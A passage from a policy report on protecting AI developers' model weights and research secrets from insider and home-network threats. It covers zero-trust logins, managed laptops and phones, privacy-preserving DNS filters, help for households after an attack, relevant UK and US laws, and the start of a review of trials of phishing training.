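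These laws can still help an employer justify monitoring that is already lawful. A company that must protect model weights from insiders has a stronger reason to log access to them than a company with no such duty. That reason is strongest for monitoring the servers that store the weights, and much weaker for monitoring an employee's home computer, which should never hold them.

### What developers have committed to

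Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws required them. RAND describes such frameworks as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's security levels for model weights. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, ASL-3, which covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and those a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic announced controls such as requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These two controls operate on company systems and would work wherever an employee was.

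Much of what the public knows about how developers monitor their staff comes from journalists, including the Financial Times's reporting on Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if developers fully comply with California's law, the public might not learn much more, because a developer that keeps its unreleased weights on its own servers could explain how it protects them without mentioning employees' homes.

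## How can work be kept apart from private devices and home networks?

An employer has little reason to look inside a private phone or computer that holds no work files or work passwords and has no access to work systems. An attacker who breaks into such a device can still do its owner a lot of harm, but will find little that belongs to the company. An AI developer can mostly achieve this separation by giving staff work devices, refusing logins from all other devices, and treating every home network as if an attacker already controlled it.

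Security specialists call this approach zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out its principles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that follows them checks both the person and the device whenever somebody asks for a resource, such as a code repository. It does not trust a device just because of where it connects from or who owns it. Rose and colleagues compare the alternative to an airport, where everyone who has passed security is trusted throughout the boarding area. A zero-trust company puts its checks as close as it can to each resource, like a checkpoint at each gate.

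They advise people who work remotely to assume that the local network is hostile, and that someone may be watching and altering everything they send over it. This assumption saves the employer from having to find out which home networks are hostile. If a login is safe on the worst network, the employer doesn't need to scan an engineer's router or count the devices in her flat. Companies don't have to design such a system from scratch. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on example systems for staff who work from anywhere, and *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes them.

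### One login from a kitchen table

Suppose an engineer wants to read an experiment's results at home, where an attacker controls her router and her housemate's computer has malware.

An employee working from a shared flat starts with a managed laptop, which her employer owns, encrypts and updates, and on which it decides what programs can run. At ISL3, the third of RAND's security levels for research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend that the company switch off ports and services she does not need, and keep the ability to destroy the disk's encryption keys remotely if the laptop is stolen. Switching off services matters in a shared flat because malware on a housemate's computer, or an attacker who controls the router, can search the network for other machines and try to break in through any service that accepts connections. A well-maintained laptop has few openings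 for them to use, although a flaw that nobody has fixed yet might still let them in.

The laptop then has to make an encrypted connection to the company. It finds the login server's address through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. By default, it sends its lookups to whichever DNS server the router specifies. An attacker who changes that setting on the router can record every lookup and send back false answers.

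Russian military intelligence has hijacked DNS lookups through home and small-office routers on a large scale. In the router networks that US authorities exposed in 2024, attackers mostly used the devices to hide behind, but in this campaign they also spied on the people using them. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) dates the campaign to August 2025 or earlier and counts more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected. In most cases the attackers recorded the lookups and let the connection go through to the real site. For a few chosen targets they gave a false address, so the victim's browser connected to the attackers' server instead of, for example, Outlook's webmail. Britain and the United States issued a joint advisory on the campaign, and a summary by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, describes logins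 to Microsoft 365 and other cloud services as the main target.

Encryption should expose a trick like this. A genuine site proves its identity with a certificate, and the attackers' certificate was invalid, so the victim's browser displayed a warning. The attackers could read the traffic only if the victim ignored this warning. They could then take the victim's password and also the token that a browser sends after its user has logged in. With the token, they needed neither the password nor the one-time code (Krebs on Security, 2026).

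On a managed laptop, the employer can remove the option to click past that warning. It can also send all the laptop's traffic, including lookups, through an encrypted tunnel to the company. The attacker on the router can still see that she is working and roughly how much data she is moving, and can cut off her connection. Malware on the housemate's computer could do no more than this, since it would first have to trick the laptop into sending its traffic through that computer, and the traffic would still be encrypted.

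She logs in with a key that cannot leave the hardware that holds it. The company's server sends a fresh random number, the hardware signs it, and the server checks the signature. A recording of the exchange can't be reused, because the next number will be different. The key can be stored on a separate security key or in a chip inside the laptop. The chip also identifies the machine. She could plug a separate security key into her housemate's computer, and malware there could then use whatever she had opened. Rose and colleagues say that a person's credentials are not enough to identify a device. If LastPass had required a key stored in a company laptop, the thief would have needed more than the engineer's master password and a stolen cookie.

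A hardware key also removes a link that often remains between work accounts and private phones. If staff receive login codes by text message or in an app on their own phones, attackers have a reason to target those phones, even if no work document has ever been opened on them.

The next step is a device posture check, which tests the laptop's security state. The company's software might check whether the disk is encrypted, which updates are installed and whether the security program is running. It then allows or refuses the connection based on the results, the engineer's role and the resource she wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include device posture in access decisions from ISL3 upwards. The housemate's computer should already have been refused because it has no key, and the attacker on the router cannot change the results without breaking the encryption. However, malware that has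 taken over the laptop may be able to falsify the results, and a fully updated laptop with none of the faults the check looks for can still have malware on it.

Finally, the company gives her access to the experiment's results for a limited time. Permission to open one resource does not extend to others. Under ISL3, administrators, who can do the most damage, get extra privileges only for the duration of a stated task. At Disney, by contrast, one stolen login gave access to thousands of Slack channels.

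Short sessions alone would not stop a thief who copies the session quickly. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how malware steals the cookies that keep a browser logged in, sometimes after waiting for the victim to log in somewhere new, and sends them to the attacker. Many of these cookies stay valid for a long time, so criminals bundle and sell them, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026).

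To defend against cookie theft, Google's Chrome browser now creates a key in the computer's security chip for each session. Chrome has to prove that it still holds the key whenever it renews the cookie, so a cookie copied to another computer soon stops working. Google released this for Chrome on Windows in April 2026 and turned it on by default for users of Workspace, its office software, in May. The website has to support it as well. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says the feature lowers the risk of session theft. Some risk remains, because malware on the engineer's own laptop could still act through her open session while the laptop is running.

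### The monitoring that remains

A zero-trust company still monitors a great deal. Rose and colleagues recommend that it collect as much information as possible about its devices, network traffic and access requests. An employer that does so will know when the engineer logged in and from which internet address, and so roughly where she was and how late she worked. But it gets this information from its own systems and needs no data from her phone, router or housemate.

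Microsoft's *What information can my organization see when I enroll my device?* explains what employers can see through Intune, its software for managing phones and computers. On a company-owned Windows machine, they can look up file names, running programs and log entries. They can't use Intune to see the contents of documents, but a file name such as "divorce lawyer fees" already reveals something private. A work device can therefore protect an employee's privacy only if she keeps her private life off it.

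The company benefits from that too, because work passwords can end up saved in a private account used on a work laptop, as happened at Okta.

### Four ways to use a phone for work

Phones are harder to separate than laptops, because most people would rather carry one. An employer has four main options.

An employer can buy a phone for work and control all of it. Apple calls an iPhone managed this way "supervised". The employer can instead let staff add a work profile, a separate area for work apps that it manages, to their own Android phones. On a private iPhone, the nearest equivalent is User Enrollment, which keeps work data on a separate encrypted part of the phone's storage. The employer can also install nothing and let staff open work sites in an ordinary browser.

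For iPhones, the table below relies on Apple's *Managing Devices and Corporate Data* (2022) and its more recent *Device management service User Enrollment information*, with some details from Microsoft's Intune documentation. Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?* is the source for the Android column. The last column is based on how websites generally work.

| | Fully managed iPhone | Android work profile | Apple User Enrollment | Browser only |
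|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Employer | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| What the employer can see | All installed apps, phone number, serial number, and location if the phone is lost | Model, serial number, phone number, network carrier and system version, plus apps, network activity and location data inside the work profile | Work apps, installed certificates and management settings, security status | Internet address, type of browser, activity on the work site |
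| What it can change | Apps, updates, most settings and the route of internet traffic | Work apps, screen-lock rules, copying between the work and private sides | Work apps and accounts, a simple passcode rule, some restrictions; it can also lock the phone | Nothing on the phone, though it can end the session |
| What it can erase | The whole phone | The work profile | Work apps and their data | Nothing that the employee has saved |
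| What it cannot see through these tools | Private messages, private email, photos, stored browsing history | Private apps, their data and how the owner uses them | Private apps and data, location, serial number, phone number | Other apps, other websites, most of the phone's security state |

Browsing on a company phone may not be private, despite the words "cannot see browsing history" in the last row. Apple says that management software can never read an employee's messages or browsing history, even on a supervised phone. But the employer can send all of that phone's internet traffic through its own server, where it could record which sites the employee visits. It can also read work email on its mail server without accessing the phone.

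Android also has an arrangement between those in the first two columns, in which the company owns the phone but leaves part of it for private use. The employer still can't see the private apps or their data, but it can ban particular private apps, turn off the camera, block outgoing calls and reset the whole phone. A reset would delete any family photographs the employee hasn't saved elsewhere.

The two options for private phones don't fully separate work from private use either. With User Enrollment, an employer can switch off Siri, block screenshots and request that the phone's screen be mirrored through AirPlay, which shows one Apple device's screen on another device. A work profile gives the employer the phone's serial number, which User Enrollment does not. With a work profile, location data comes only from work apps and, according to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices,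 only if the app needs it and the owner has given permission.

Employees also have to know which method their employer uses, because two people who both "enrolled" their private iPhones for work may have agreed to quite different things. Apple supports other ways of enrolling a private iPhone, and describes the profile-based method as among those that give IT departments the most control. That method is a type of Device Enrollment, which Microsoft recommends to companies that find User Enrollment too limited for private phones.

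Work profiles and User Enrollment are good at stopping ordinary leaks. The employer can prevent staff from copying text from a work app into a private one, or from opening a confidential attachment there. But both halves of the phone run on the same operating system, and spyware that controls it may be able to read the work half and can certainly use the microphone. This is a good reason for the ban on private devices at ISL3, even if they keep work and private data separate.

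A browser-only session is the most private option for employees but the least secure for the company, because the employer will probably never know if malware on the device records the screen and keyboard. The LastPass engineer used a similar setup when he opened his work vault on his home computer.

Rose and colleagues allow private devices to reach some resources and not others, which seems the sensible way to use all four options. The holiday calendar can be open to any browser. Ordinary work email could go in a work profile or under User Enrollment. Research code and training methods belong only on company devices, and if staff need them on a phone, the company should buy it. The employer then has its greatest powers over a phone with nothing private on it, so an employee who carries two phones gives up less privacy than one who lets her employer manage her personal phone.

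### Checking a private phone without searching it

An employer that allows private phones for work will want to know whether they are reasonably secure. A posture check on a private Android phone can collect very little. Bayton lists three things it shows the employer: whether the phone has a screen lock, whether its storage is encrypted, and which system version it runs.

A check that covers only disk encryption and the operating system version can miss outdated programs. At LastPass, the attacker got in through an old version of Plex, a program for streaming films, on an engineer's private computer. That computer could have passed the check and still let the attacker in. To catch the problem, LastPass would have needed a list of the programs on the machine, and such a list can reveal a good deal about someone's health, religion or love life, so it is better to keep the vault off that machine.

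Android phones and iPhones both have some disclosure built in. Before setting up a work profile, Android owners must install an app that describes what data it captures, and accept its terms. iPhone owners can see what their employer manages once they have signed in with their work account. Intune users can check the status of their own phones without waiting for the IT department to tell them what is wrong.

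The explanations are not always accurate for a given phone. Microsoft's general page for employees lists the serial number and the IMEI, a phone's permanent identification number, among the things an employer can "always" see. According to its User Enrollment documentation, Intune collects neither. A company can write its own privacy notice in Intune's app, but iPhone owners get the same text under User Enrollment as under the more intrusive Device Enrollment. An employer that uses both would have to write a notice that is accurate for both, or explain the difference elsewhere.

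A well-designed check would list each item it reads and why the company needs it, and give the owner time to fix a fault before locking her out. It would send the employer only a pass or fail where that is enough. It would keep only the latest result, because the company needs to know whether the phone is safe now and has little use for a record of how promptly its owner installed past updates.

The four questions that distinguish a free security key from a keystroke logger also apply here. A basic check through a work profile sends the phone's security state, serial number and phone number. The IT staff who manage the system can read this data, and perhaps the software's vendor can too. Little of it could be used against an employee, except evidence that they habitually ignore updates, though location data from work apps could be more damaging.

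Whether an employee can keep work off her private phone depends on her employer. Google's *What is an Android Work Profile?* explains how the phone's owner can delete the profile, and Apple lets people leave User Enrollment whenever they want. Both steps remove the work data and leave the rest alone. But if she needs a phone for her job, the right to delete the profile is of little use unless the company offers her one.

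An employer that takes full control of a private phone does badly on all four questions. It may be able to see every app and erase everything on the phone, including data that belongs to the employee's family. Remote erasure also raises legal questions in the United States.

### Where separation runs out

None of this stops the engineer from remembering a training method she has read and explaining it to a friend. At ISL3 the company blocks or limits screenshots, printing and copying to unmanaged apps, but she can still photograph the screen with her own phone. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill.

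At ISL4 the company can make such leaks easier to trace. It can put a unique marker in each person's copy of a document, or give teams slightly different versions of a training recipe and watch for one to appear outside. An altered setting might still identify the version after someone photographs the recipe or reads it aloud. But the company learns of the leak only after it has happened, and it has nothing to trace if a friend passes on just the general idea.

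Separating devices and networks also doesn't block sound. If the engineer discusses her results on a video call, the malware on her housemate's computer may be able to record her through its microphone. A headset keeps her colleagues' voices out of the room, but the microphone could still pick up hers. She could take these calls in another room or save the most sensitive ones for the office. ISL5 requires all work on insights to happen on secured company premises.

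A managed laptop also doesn't stop its authorised user from stealing files. Linwei Ding used a managed laptop to copy Google's. To catch someone like him, a company has to control what leaves its own systems. ISL3 includes software that monitors for research data leaving those systems and can block it.

Separation also requires the company to buy a second phone for many employees, replace lost keys and help people who can't log in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for model weights, because protecting insights restricts more of the working day.

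An employee may fail a posture check at two in the morning, when a training run has crashed, because the laptop needs an update. If this happens often, some people will start sending files to their private accounts to get their work done, which is what the controls were meant to prevent. In 2020, Rose and colleagues listed user experience among the gaps in knowledge about zero trust. A company can learn some of this by measuring how often it locks out people who have done nothing wrong and how long they wait for help.

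Keeping work off private devices doesn't make the household safer. If the Disney employee had kept his work logins off his home computer, the hacker would have had a much harder time getting into Slack, but could have harmed his family just as much. An employer can offer to help protect the household, for example with security keys for private accounts or a DNS filter for the home, as long as the safety of its own systems doesn't depend on anyone accepting the offer.

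## How can an employer help secure a home without watching it?

An employer can pay for a safer router, a filter against malicious sites, a password manager and security keys. It can show staff the free high-security settings that Google and Apple offer, and pay for someone to help a family after an attack. None of this requires the employer to know what anyone in the household does online, but some of the products will reveal a great deal of that activity to the employer unless it sets them up carefully.

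Helping employees secure their private devices and accounts is useful even if they never use them for work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warns in *Cyber security high risk individuals* that attackers may see private accounts and devices as "easier" targets. *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch, FY 2027* (Schuman, Wong and Vitka, 2026) describes how attackers can use details from the private account of someone who works in Congress to write a convincing message to a work account, or use what they find to harass or coerce the account's owner. Blackmail could turn an honest engineer into a malicious insider even if she kept her work off her private phone.

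### A router that updates itself

A router needs replacing once its maker stops fixing its security flaws. Most of the routers that Volt Typhoon took over had reached that point. The employer should pick a model that installs updates automatically, comes with a unique administrator password, and has a published end-of-support date. These facts are easier to check in Britain, where since April 2024 the law has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices and required makers to state how long they will provide updates.

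Most recent routers can also run a second Wi-Fi network, often labelled "guest". Devices on the guest network can reach the internet but not the devices on the main one. If the work laptop has a network to itself, malware on a housemate's computer can't find or connect to it. The router enforces this separation, though, so an attacker who controls the router can remove it. A managed laptop should be safe on a hostile network anyway, so the second network adds only modest protection for the company. The family may benefit more, by putting a cheap camera or an old television on a separate network from the computer they use for banking.

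Many routers now come with an app and an online account. Whoever holds the account can usually see each connected device's name and when it joined, which is enough to work out when a teenager came home. The employee should therefore create the account herself, with a private email address. An employer that adds the router to its own management system is monitoring the home as well as securing it.

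### One evening's lookups

*Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)* describes a DNS service that the NCSC runs to block malicious sites for British public bodies. Analysts compile a list of malicious domains from commercial, internal and open sources. When somebody tries to visit one, the service changes the DNS response so that they see a page saying the site may be malicious. It doesn't block legal content such as gambling or pornography.

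Suppose an engineer lives with her husband, their 16-year-old daughter and a lodger, and her employer pays for a filter of this kind on the home router. One evening someone looks up a fertility clinic at 8:04 and a union for technology workers at 8:31. At 8:47 someone taps a link to a fake delivery site, sent in a text message about an undelivered parcel.

The router sends all three names to the filter service. The service returns the real addresses of the clinic and the union, and both sites load. The delivery site is on its list, so it returns the address of a warning page instead. The service has to receive each name, the time of the request and the household's internet address. It doesn't receive the pages anyone opened on the clinic's site or what they typed there, but the clinic's name alone is sensitive information.

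In the first set-up, the employer buys a business product and adds the household as if it were a small branch office. Such products let the customer see the data. The NCSC's service gives organisations dashboards and logs, and Sophos, a security company, lets customers see data from its DNS filter for 90 days. A security officer could open the log weeks later and find all three lookups. The log would not show which of the four people made them, so he might wrongly conclude that the engineer, rather than the lodger, is joining a union. If the filter runs as an app on each device, the log may include the device's name, and he would then know who made each lookup.

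In the second set-up, the employer buys sign-up codes from an outside provider, and the household opens its own account with a private email address. The provider answers harmless lookups without storing them. It keeps a record of blocked lookups for 24 hours, in case the family asks why a site didn't load, and then deletes it. Every three months it sends the employer the total number of blocked lookups across all households. The contract forbids the provider to share anything more, even if the employer is investigating someone.

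| | Employer has the dashboard | Outside provider reports totals |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 8:04 | Loads. The employer can read the entry for 90 days | Loads. Nobody stores the lookup |
| Union, 8:31 | Loads. The employer can read the entry for 90 days | Loads. Nobody stores the lookup |
| Fake delivery site, 8:47 | Blocked. The employer can read the entry for 90 days | Blocked. The provider deletes the entry after a day and adds one to the total |
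| A device at home keeps contacting a server that controls malware | The security team may notice and call the engineer | The provider warns the household, which decides whom to tell |

Both set-ups block the fake site equally well, but with the second, the employer loses early warning of an infected device in the home. That loss is real but small if the device holds no work passwords and cannot log in to work systems. The provider can also use its warning to ask the family to call the employer if the device might hold work passwords or be able to log in.

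The household still has to trust the provider, which briefly handles every lookup. Quick deletion helps more than a promise of confidentiality, because the provider can't leak a deleted log or give it to a court. The engineer's work laptop sends its lookups through the company's tunnel, so if she visits the clinic's site on that laptop, her employer may have a record whichever filter she has at home.

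A filter on the router covers every device in the home, including the television, but it doesn't protect a phone away from home. It also fails if an attacker changes the router's DNS setting, as Russian military intelligence did in the campaign Microsoft described. An app on the phone or laptop avoids both problems by sending encrypted lookups directly to the filter. Neither version can block a site that is too new to be on the list, or malware that connects to a numerical address without looking up a name.

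An employer might not need to buy anything. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit foundation, runs a free public filter. In Britain, internet providers block malicious sites using data collected through the NCSC's Share and Defend programme, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC and BT block a billion dangerous clicks*. The broadband company BT offers customers a filter for all devices on their home connection, which they can turn on or off themselves under its *Web Threat Protect terms and conditions* (2026). A paid filter would add little in a home that already has one of these.

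The published figures on protective DNS are large, but they don't show how many thefts the filters prevented. Between 2017 and 2024, the NCSC's service handled more than 2.5 trillion requests and blocked access to 1.5 million malicious domains, according to Brian Sims of Security Matters magazine. Computer Weekly puts the blocks under Share and Defend at almost a billion. These blocks may include one person tapping the same bad link several times, and many people would have closed the fake page before typing a password.

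### When a total identifies someone

Reporting only totals protects households as long as enough of them contribute to each total. If the provider reports by office and the Zurich office has one enrolled household, the office's total is that household's number. With two households, either can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's.

Subtracting one total from another can also expose a single household in a larger group. Suppose the provider reports 84 blocked lookups for the 30 enrolled households in London, and 77 for the 29 of them whose employee works in research. The remaining household had seven. If the company's lawyer is the only enrolled person outside research, everyone who reads both figures knows whose household it was. A breakdown by type of site would be worse, since it might show that the lawyer's family kept trying to reach fake pharmacies.

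A single infected device can stand out even in a large group. Malware that tries to contact its control server once a minute produces 1,440 blocked lookups a day. If the company's usual total is a few hundred a quarter, a jump to 20,000 almost certainly comes from one home, and colleagues may guess whose it is if they remember someone complaining about a slow computer.

The provider can prevent most of this by giving one figure for the whole company, with no breakdown by office, team, date or type of site. It can round the figure to the nearest ten, which would have turned both London numbers into 80. It can count no more than ten blocked lookups per household, so that one infected machine doesn't dominate the total. It can also wait until, say, 50 households have enrolled before reporting anything. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but a developer with 12 employees should probably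 get no statistics at all.

Enrolment figures need the same care. If 19 of 20 people on a team have signed up, a manager may wonder about the last one, and the offer is no longer quite voluntary. If the employer buys a fixed batch of codes for everyone, at a price that doesn't depend on use, even the invoice won't show how many people signed up.

### Password managers, keys and passkeys

A family password manager gives each person an encrypted vault and usually a shared one for accounts such as streaming. Its main benefit is that nobody has to remember passwords, so every account can have a different one, and a thief who steals one can't use it elsewhere. Some makers, including 1Password, give employees of business customers a free family account, separate from the company's, with vaults that the employer pays for but cannot open.

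The employer should keep private and work password vaults separate, to avoid a repeat of LastPass's linked vaults, and give each adult in the home a security key for the private vault. A password manager doesn't help much on a computer that already has malware, because the malware can wait until the owner opens the vault.

A passkey works on the same principle as a security key, but it is usually stored on the owner's phone or in a password manager, which copies it to her other devices. This is cheaper and more convenient than carrying a key, but it makes the account that stores the passkeys the most important one to protect. An employer could sensibly offer each adult two security keys, one of them a spare, for that account and for email, and suggest passkeys for everything else.

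Messaging accounts need the same attention. In April 2026 the NCSC warned that attackers were targeting messaging apps and advised people to use passkeys on WhatsApp and Signal, according to WiredGov's *NCSC warns of messaging app targeting*. The NCSC also told them to check regularly which devices are linked to their accounts, since an attacker who links a device can read new messages without touching the victim's phone.

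The evidence on login protection is better than the evidence on filters, though most of it comes from the companies that run the accounts. In Google's 2019 study, still the most cited, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, and no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Criminals now routinely relay codes through fake login pages and steal cookies, so the figures for text messages are probably too high today.

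In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) estimated that a second login step cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2% for Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity, and by 98.6% for those whose passwords had already leaked. Authenticator apps did better than text messages. These estimates describe accounts that employers manage, where an administrator can insist on the second step. An employer that posts security keys to employees' families doesn't know how many will be used. Schuman and colleagues say that a handful of basic steps can "dramatically" improve the security of congressional staff, but they give no figures on how many people keep using the tools.

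### High-security settings for phones and accounts

Google's Advanced Protection is a free setting for people whom skilled attackers may target. It requires a passkey or security key at login, limits which outside apps can read the account's email and files, and checks downloads more strictly. It also makes account recovery slower and harder, because attackers sometimes pretend to be a locked-out owner. A real owner who has lost both keys may have to wait several days. Since 2025, Android phones have had a setting with the same name that blocks apps from unknown sources, among other things.

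Apple's Lockdown Mode protects the device itself. It is meant for people who might face spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop and can infect a phone without its owner tapping anything. Such spyware often gets in through complicated features that process incoming data, so Lockdown Mode turns many of them off. The phone blocks FaceTime calls from strangers and most types of message attachment, and some websites load slowly or look broken.

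There is some field evidence that Lockdown Mode works. *Triple Threat* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. For a short time, phones in Lockdown Mode warned their users when one of the attacks was attempted. The researchers did not see that attack succeed against any phone in Lockdown Mode, though they thought NSO might have found a way to suppress the warning. The evidence concerns a few known targets and one method, and spyware makers have had years to adapt since.

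Both settings are free, so the employer mostly contributes advice, spare keys and an hour of somebody's time to set them up. On a private phone, the owner should decide whether to use them, and the employer doesn't need a screenshot proving that she turned them on. An iPhone already in Lockdown Mode can't enrol in management software, so an employee who wants both has to enrol first.

### Someone to call after an attack

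An employee who finds malware on her family's computer needs help the same evening. A good helper would have her disconnect the computer and change her passwords from a clean device, starting with her email, because whoever controls that account can reset her other passwords. They would then log out all other sessions, look for forwarding rules the attacker may have added, and call the bank. They would wipe the computer last, after saving the family photographs and any evidence the police might want.

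The Disney employee lost his job soon after he reported that he had been hacked, over what Disney said it had found on his work laptop. An employee with something embarrassing on her computer would be more likely to call a helper who doesn't report to her employer.

Companies already pay outside counsellors to give staff confidential help with debt, divorce or alcohol. They could also pay an outside provider to help staff with hacked accounts. The provider would keep the case notes and send the employer a bill without names.

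This confidentiality needs one exception. If the attacker may have obtained work passwords or company data, the company has to know quickly, as LastPass learned. The helper should explain this exception at the start of the call and, if it applies, ask the employee to report the attack herself. The report should cover only the affected work accounts and the time of the attack, so that the company can replace the passwords without learning what else was on the computer. The company also needs a rule that reporting promptly won't count against her, or some employees will wait until they are sure something was taken, which could take weeks.

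### The British scheme

The NCSC offers individuals two optional services. With account registration, a person gives the NCSC details of her private accounts, and it contacts her if it learns of an attack on one of them. Personal Internet Protection is a filter for private devices. It comes as an app, according to the British government's guidance *What to do if you think you are the victim of transnational repression*, and people can sign up for both services by email.

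The NCSC launched the filter in May 2024, before a general election. The Record's *GCHQ to protect UK election candidates' phones from cyberattacks* says it works much like the filter for public bodies. The filter warns people who try to visit a known malicious site and stops infected phones from contacting the servers that control spyware. Its list draws partly on secret sources that only the intelligence agencies have and no employer could buy.

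When the filter launched, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Expands Election Cybersecurity to Safeguard Candidates and Officials* reported that it was unclear whether the filter would be available after the election. In April 2026, the NCSC was still directing people to its services for individuals.

The NCSC's examples of people at high risk work in politics, academia, journalism and the law. Engineers at AI companies are not on that list, although a hostile state might well be more interested in them than in a parliamentary candidate. A British developer could ask the NCSC whether its researchers qualify, but it shouldn't build a programme that depends on it. As of 2024, the version for organisations was closed to most private companies.

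The British filter shows that people can get good protection without giving their employer access. But it replaces the employer with an intelligence agency, which some people will not see as an improvement. They could instead use a filter from a company or a non-profit, though it would draw on less information about threats.

### The American laws

American law on protecting officials' private devices began with the military. In 2016 senators wanted to let the Pentagon protect staff at the highest risk of attacks on their "personal devices, networks and persons", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want Off-the-Clock 'Cyber Protection' for Some Pentagon Personnel* (2016). Congress put a version of the proposal into the defence act for 2017.

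Two later laws go further and require the government to offer help. Under section 3334d of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must offer help to intelligence staff whose positions and private devices make them highly vulnerable, and must provide it to any of them who ask. Until December 2022, the law allowed this help but did not require it. Section 10308 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, passed in December 2023, requires the State Department to offer help to its own at-risk staff and allows it to help other employees on request. Staff can decline the offer under either law.

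The State Department's law has a stricter privacy rule than the law for intelligence staff, which has no consent clause. The department may not retrieve anything from a private device or account unless the help requires it and the employee has given explicit consent "prior to each time such device or account is accessed", so a single signature on joining would not be enough. A technician could comply by asking at the start of every session, but a program that gave him permanent remote access would break the rule. A filter that let the department read a household's lookups would most likely break it too, since nobody can consent before each one.

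Even the stricter rule requires only the employee's consent. But the law treats the networks her devices connect to as part of those devices, so a technician who examines her home network may see her husband's phone. A private employer should also ask for consent from every other adult whose devices or traffic the help might reveal, because those adults have their own legal rights.

Both laws also try to keep official work off private devices. They state that nothing in them should "encourage" staff to use such devices for official business. They also don't authorise help for senior officials who use private devices or accounts "in an official capacity". Without these limits, officials might treat a protected private phone as good enough for government work.

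The limit makes sense for prevention but is awkward after an attack. Schuman and colleagues acknowledge that congressional staff do use private devices for work messages and documents, especially when travelling. Employees who have broken a rule against this need help most urgently, but they also have the most reason not to ask for it. An AI developer can forbid work on private phones and still help everyone whose phone is hacked, including people who ignored the ban.

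Congress has been slower to protect its own members. Senator Ron Wyden complained in 2019 that the Senate's security office was barred from using its resources on the private devices of senators and their staff, even when foreign spies were targeting them (Congressional Record, 2019). By March 2026, Senate appropriators had encouraged the office to explore voluntary help for senators. Schuman and colleagues asked the House to pay for password managers and security keys for staff as well, and to state in law that officials may provide them.

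The Senate already pays for a service that searches data brokers and people-search sites for home addresses, phone numbers and family details, and asks for their removal (Hemingway, 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). Senators, their spouses, relatives who live with them and Senate staff can all use it. In April 2026 senators and spouses held 112 licences, 68 of them for a version with a dedicated analyst.

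An AI developer could buy the same service for its researchers, which would make convincing phishing messages and unwelcome visits a little harder. But the provider needs a list of the researchers' addresses and relatives to know what to search for. That list should stay with the provider, and the employer should never receive the search results, which could include an old court case or a former name.

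### Ownership, leaving, tax and liability

The employer's simplest option is to give employees the router and keys to keep. If it lends the router, it will eventually want it back, and the router may still hold the family's Wi-Fi password and perhaps a list of their devices. Ownership could also tempt the employer to inspect the router during an investigation. A gift costs a few hundred dollars per household and avoids both problems.

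Employees who leave should be able to keep everything the employer provided. The employer can pay for subscriptions for another six months or a year, after which the family can take over the payments or move its passwords elsewhere. All accounts should use a private email address from the start, because a family whose password manager is tied to a work address could lose access on the employee's last day. The employer also needs to plan how any DNS filter will be ended. Some services, such as the NCSC's, answer queries only from registered networks and devices. If a provider with the same rule closed an account while the family's router still used its servers, websites would stop loading.

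Tax rules vary by country and were mostly written with company cars and phones in mind. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service announced in 2016 that it would not tax employees on identity-protection services from their employer, even if no breach had occurred, though cash in place of the service doesn't qualify. The tax treatment of a router for the whole family is less certain. The employer can argue that it serves a business purpose, but that argument weakens the more the family benefits. In Britain, a non-cash gift worth up to £50 is generally exempt if it isn't a reward for work or part of the employee's contract, which would cover a security key but not a good router.

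Taxable benefits can also reduce privacy, because the payroll department has to record who accepted them. The employer may prefer to choose tax-exempt benefits, or to give everyone the same benefit and pay the tax itself.

The two American laws don't cover who pays if the help causes harm. A private employer's liability depends on the country, the contract and the kind of harm. A company that takes on a task for someone and does it carelessly can be liable, although courts are often more willing to compensate people for injuries than for money lost to fraud. A waiver that the employee signs is unlikely to bind her husband or the lodger.

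The company can lower this risk by making modest promises. "This filter blocks many known malicious sites" is accurate, while "your home is now secure" could persuade a family to stop being careful, and might be used against the company later. Households can sign up with the provider directly, so that they have a contract with whoever does the work, and the employer can check that the provider is insured. The employer should also keep its own IT staff away from family computers, because a well-meaning technician could erase years of photographs that insurance can't replace.

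## Do training, support and monitoring reduce insider risk?

The phishing training most companies deliver prevents few clicks on malicious links. Employees who feel supported by their employer seem to misbehave less, but nobody has shown that the support causes this. Logs on work systems have exposed thieves, but general monitoring of staff tends to raise their stress without improving their work. The evidence on training is the strongest because a company can send thousands of fake phishing emails and count the clicks, whereas insider thefts are too rare and too well hidden to count in the same way.

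### Trials of phishing training

In most of this training, the security team sends a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining what they missed.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested phishing training at a large company with staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees saw a training page, which they did not have to read, if they fell for an email. The other half saw no training page. The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without it 3,087 times. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, with 2,730 in the trained half and 2,155 in the other. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

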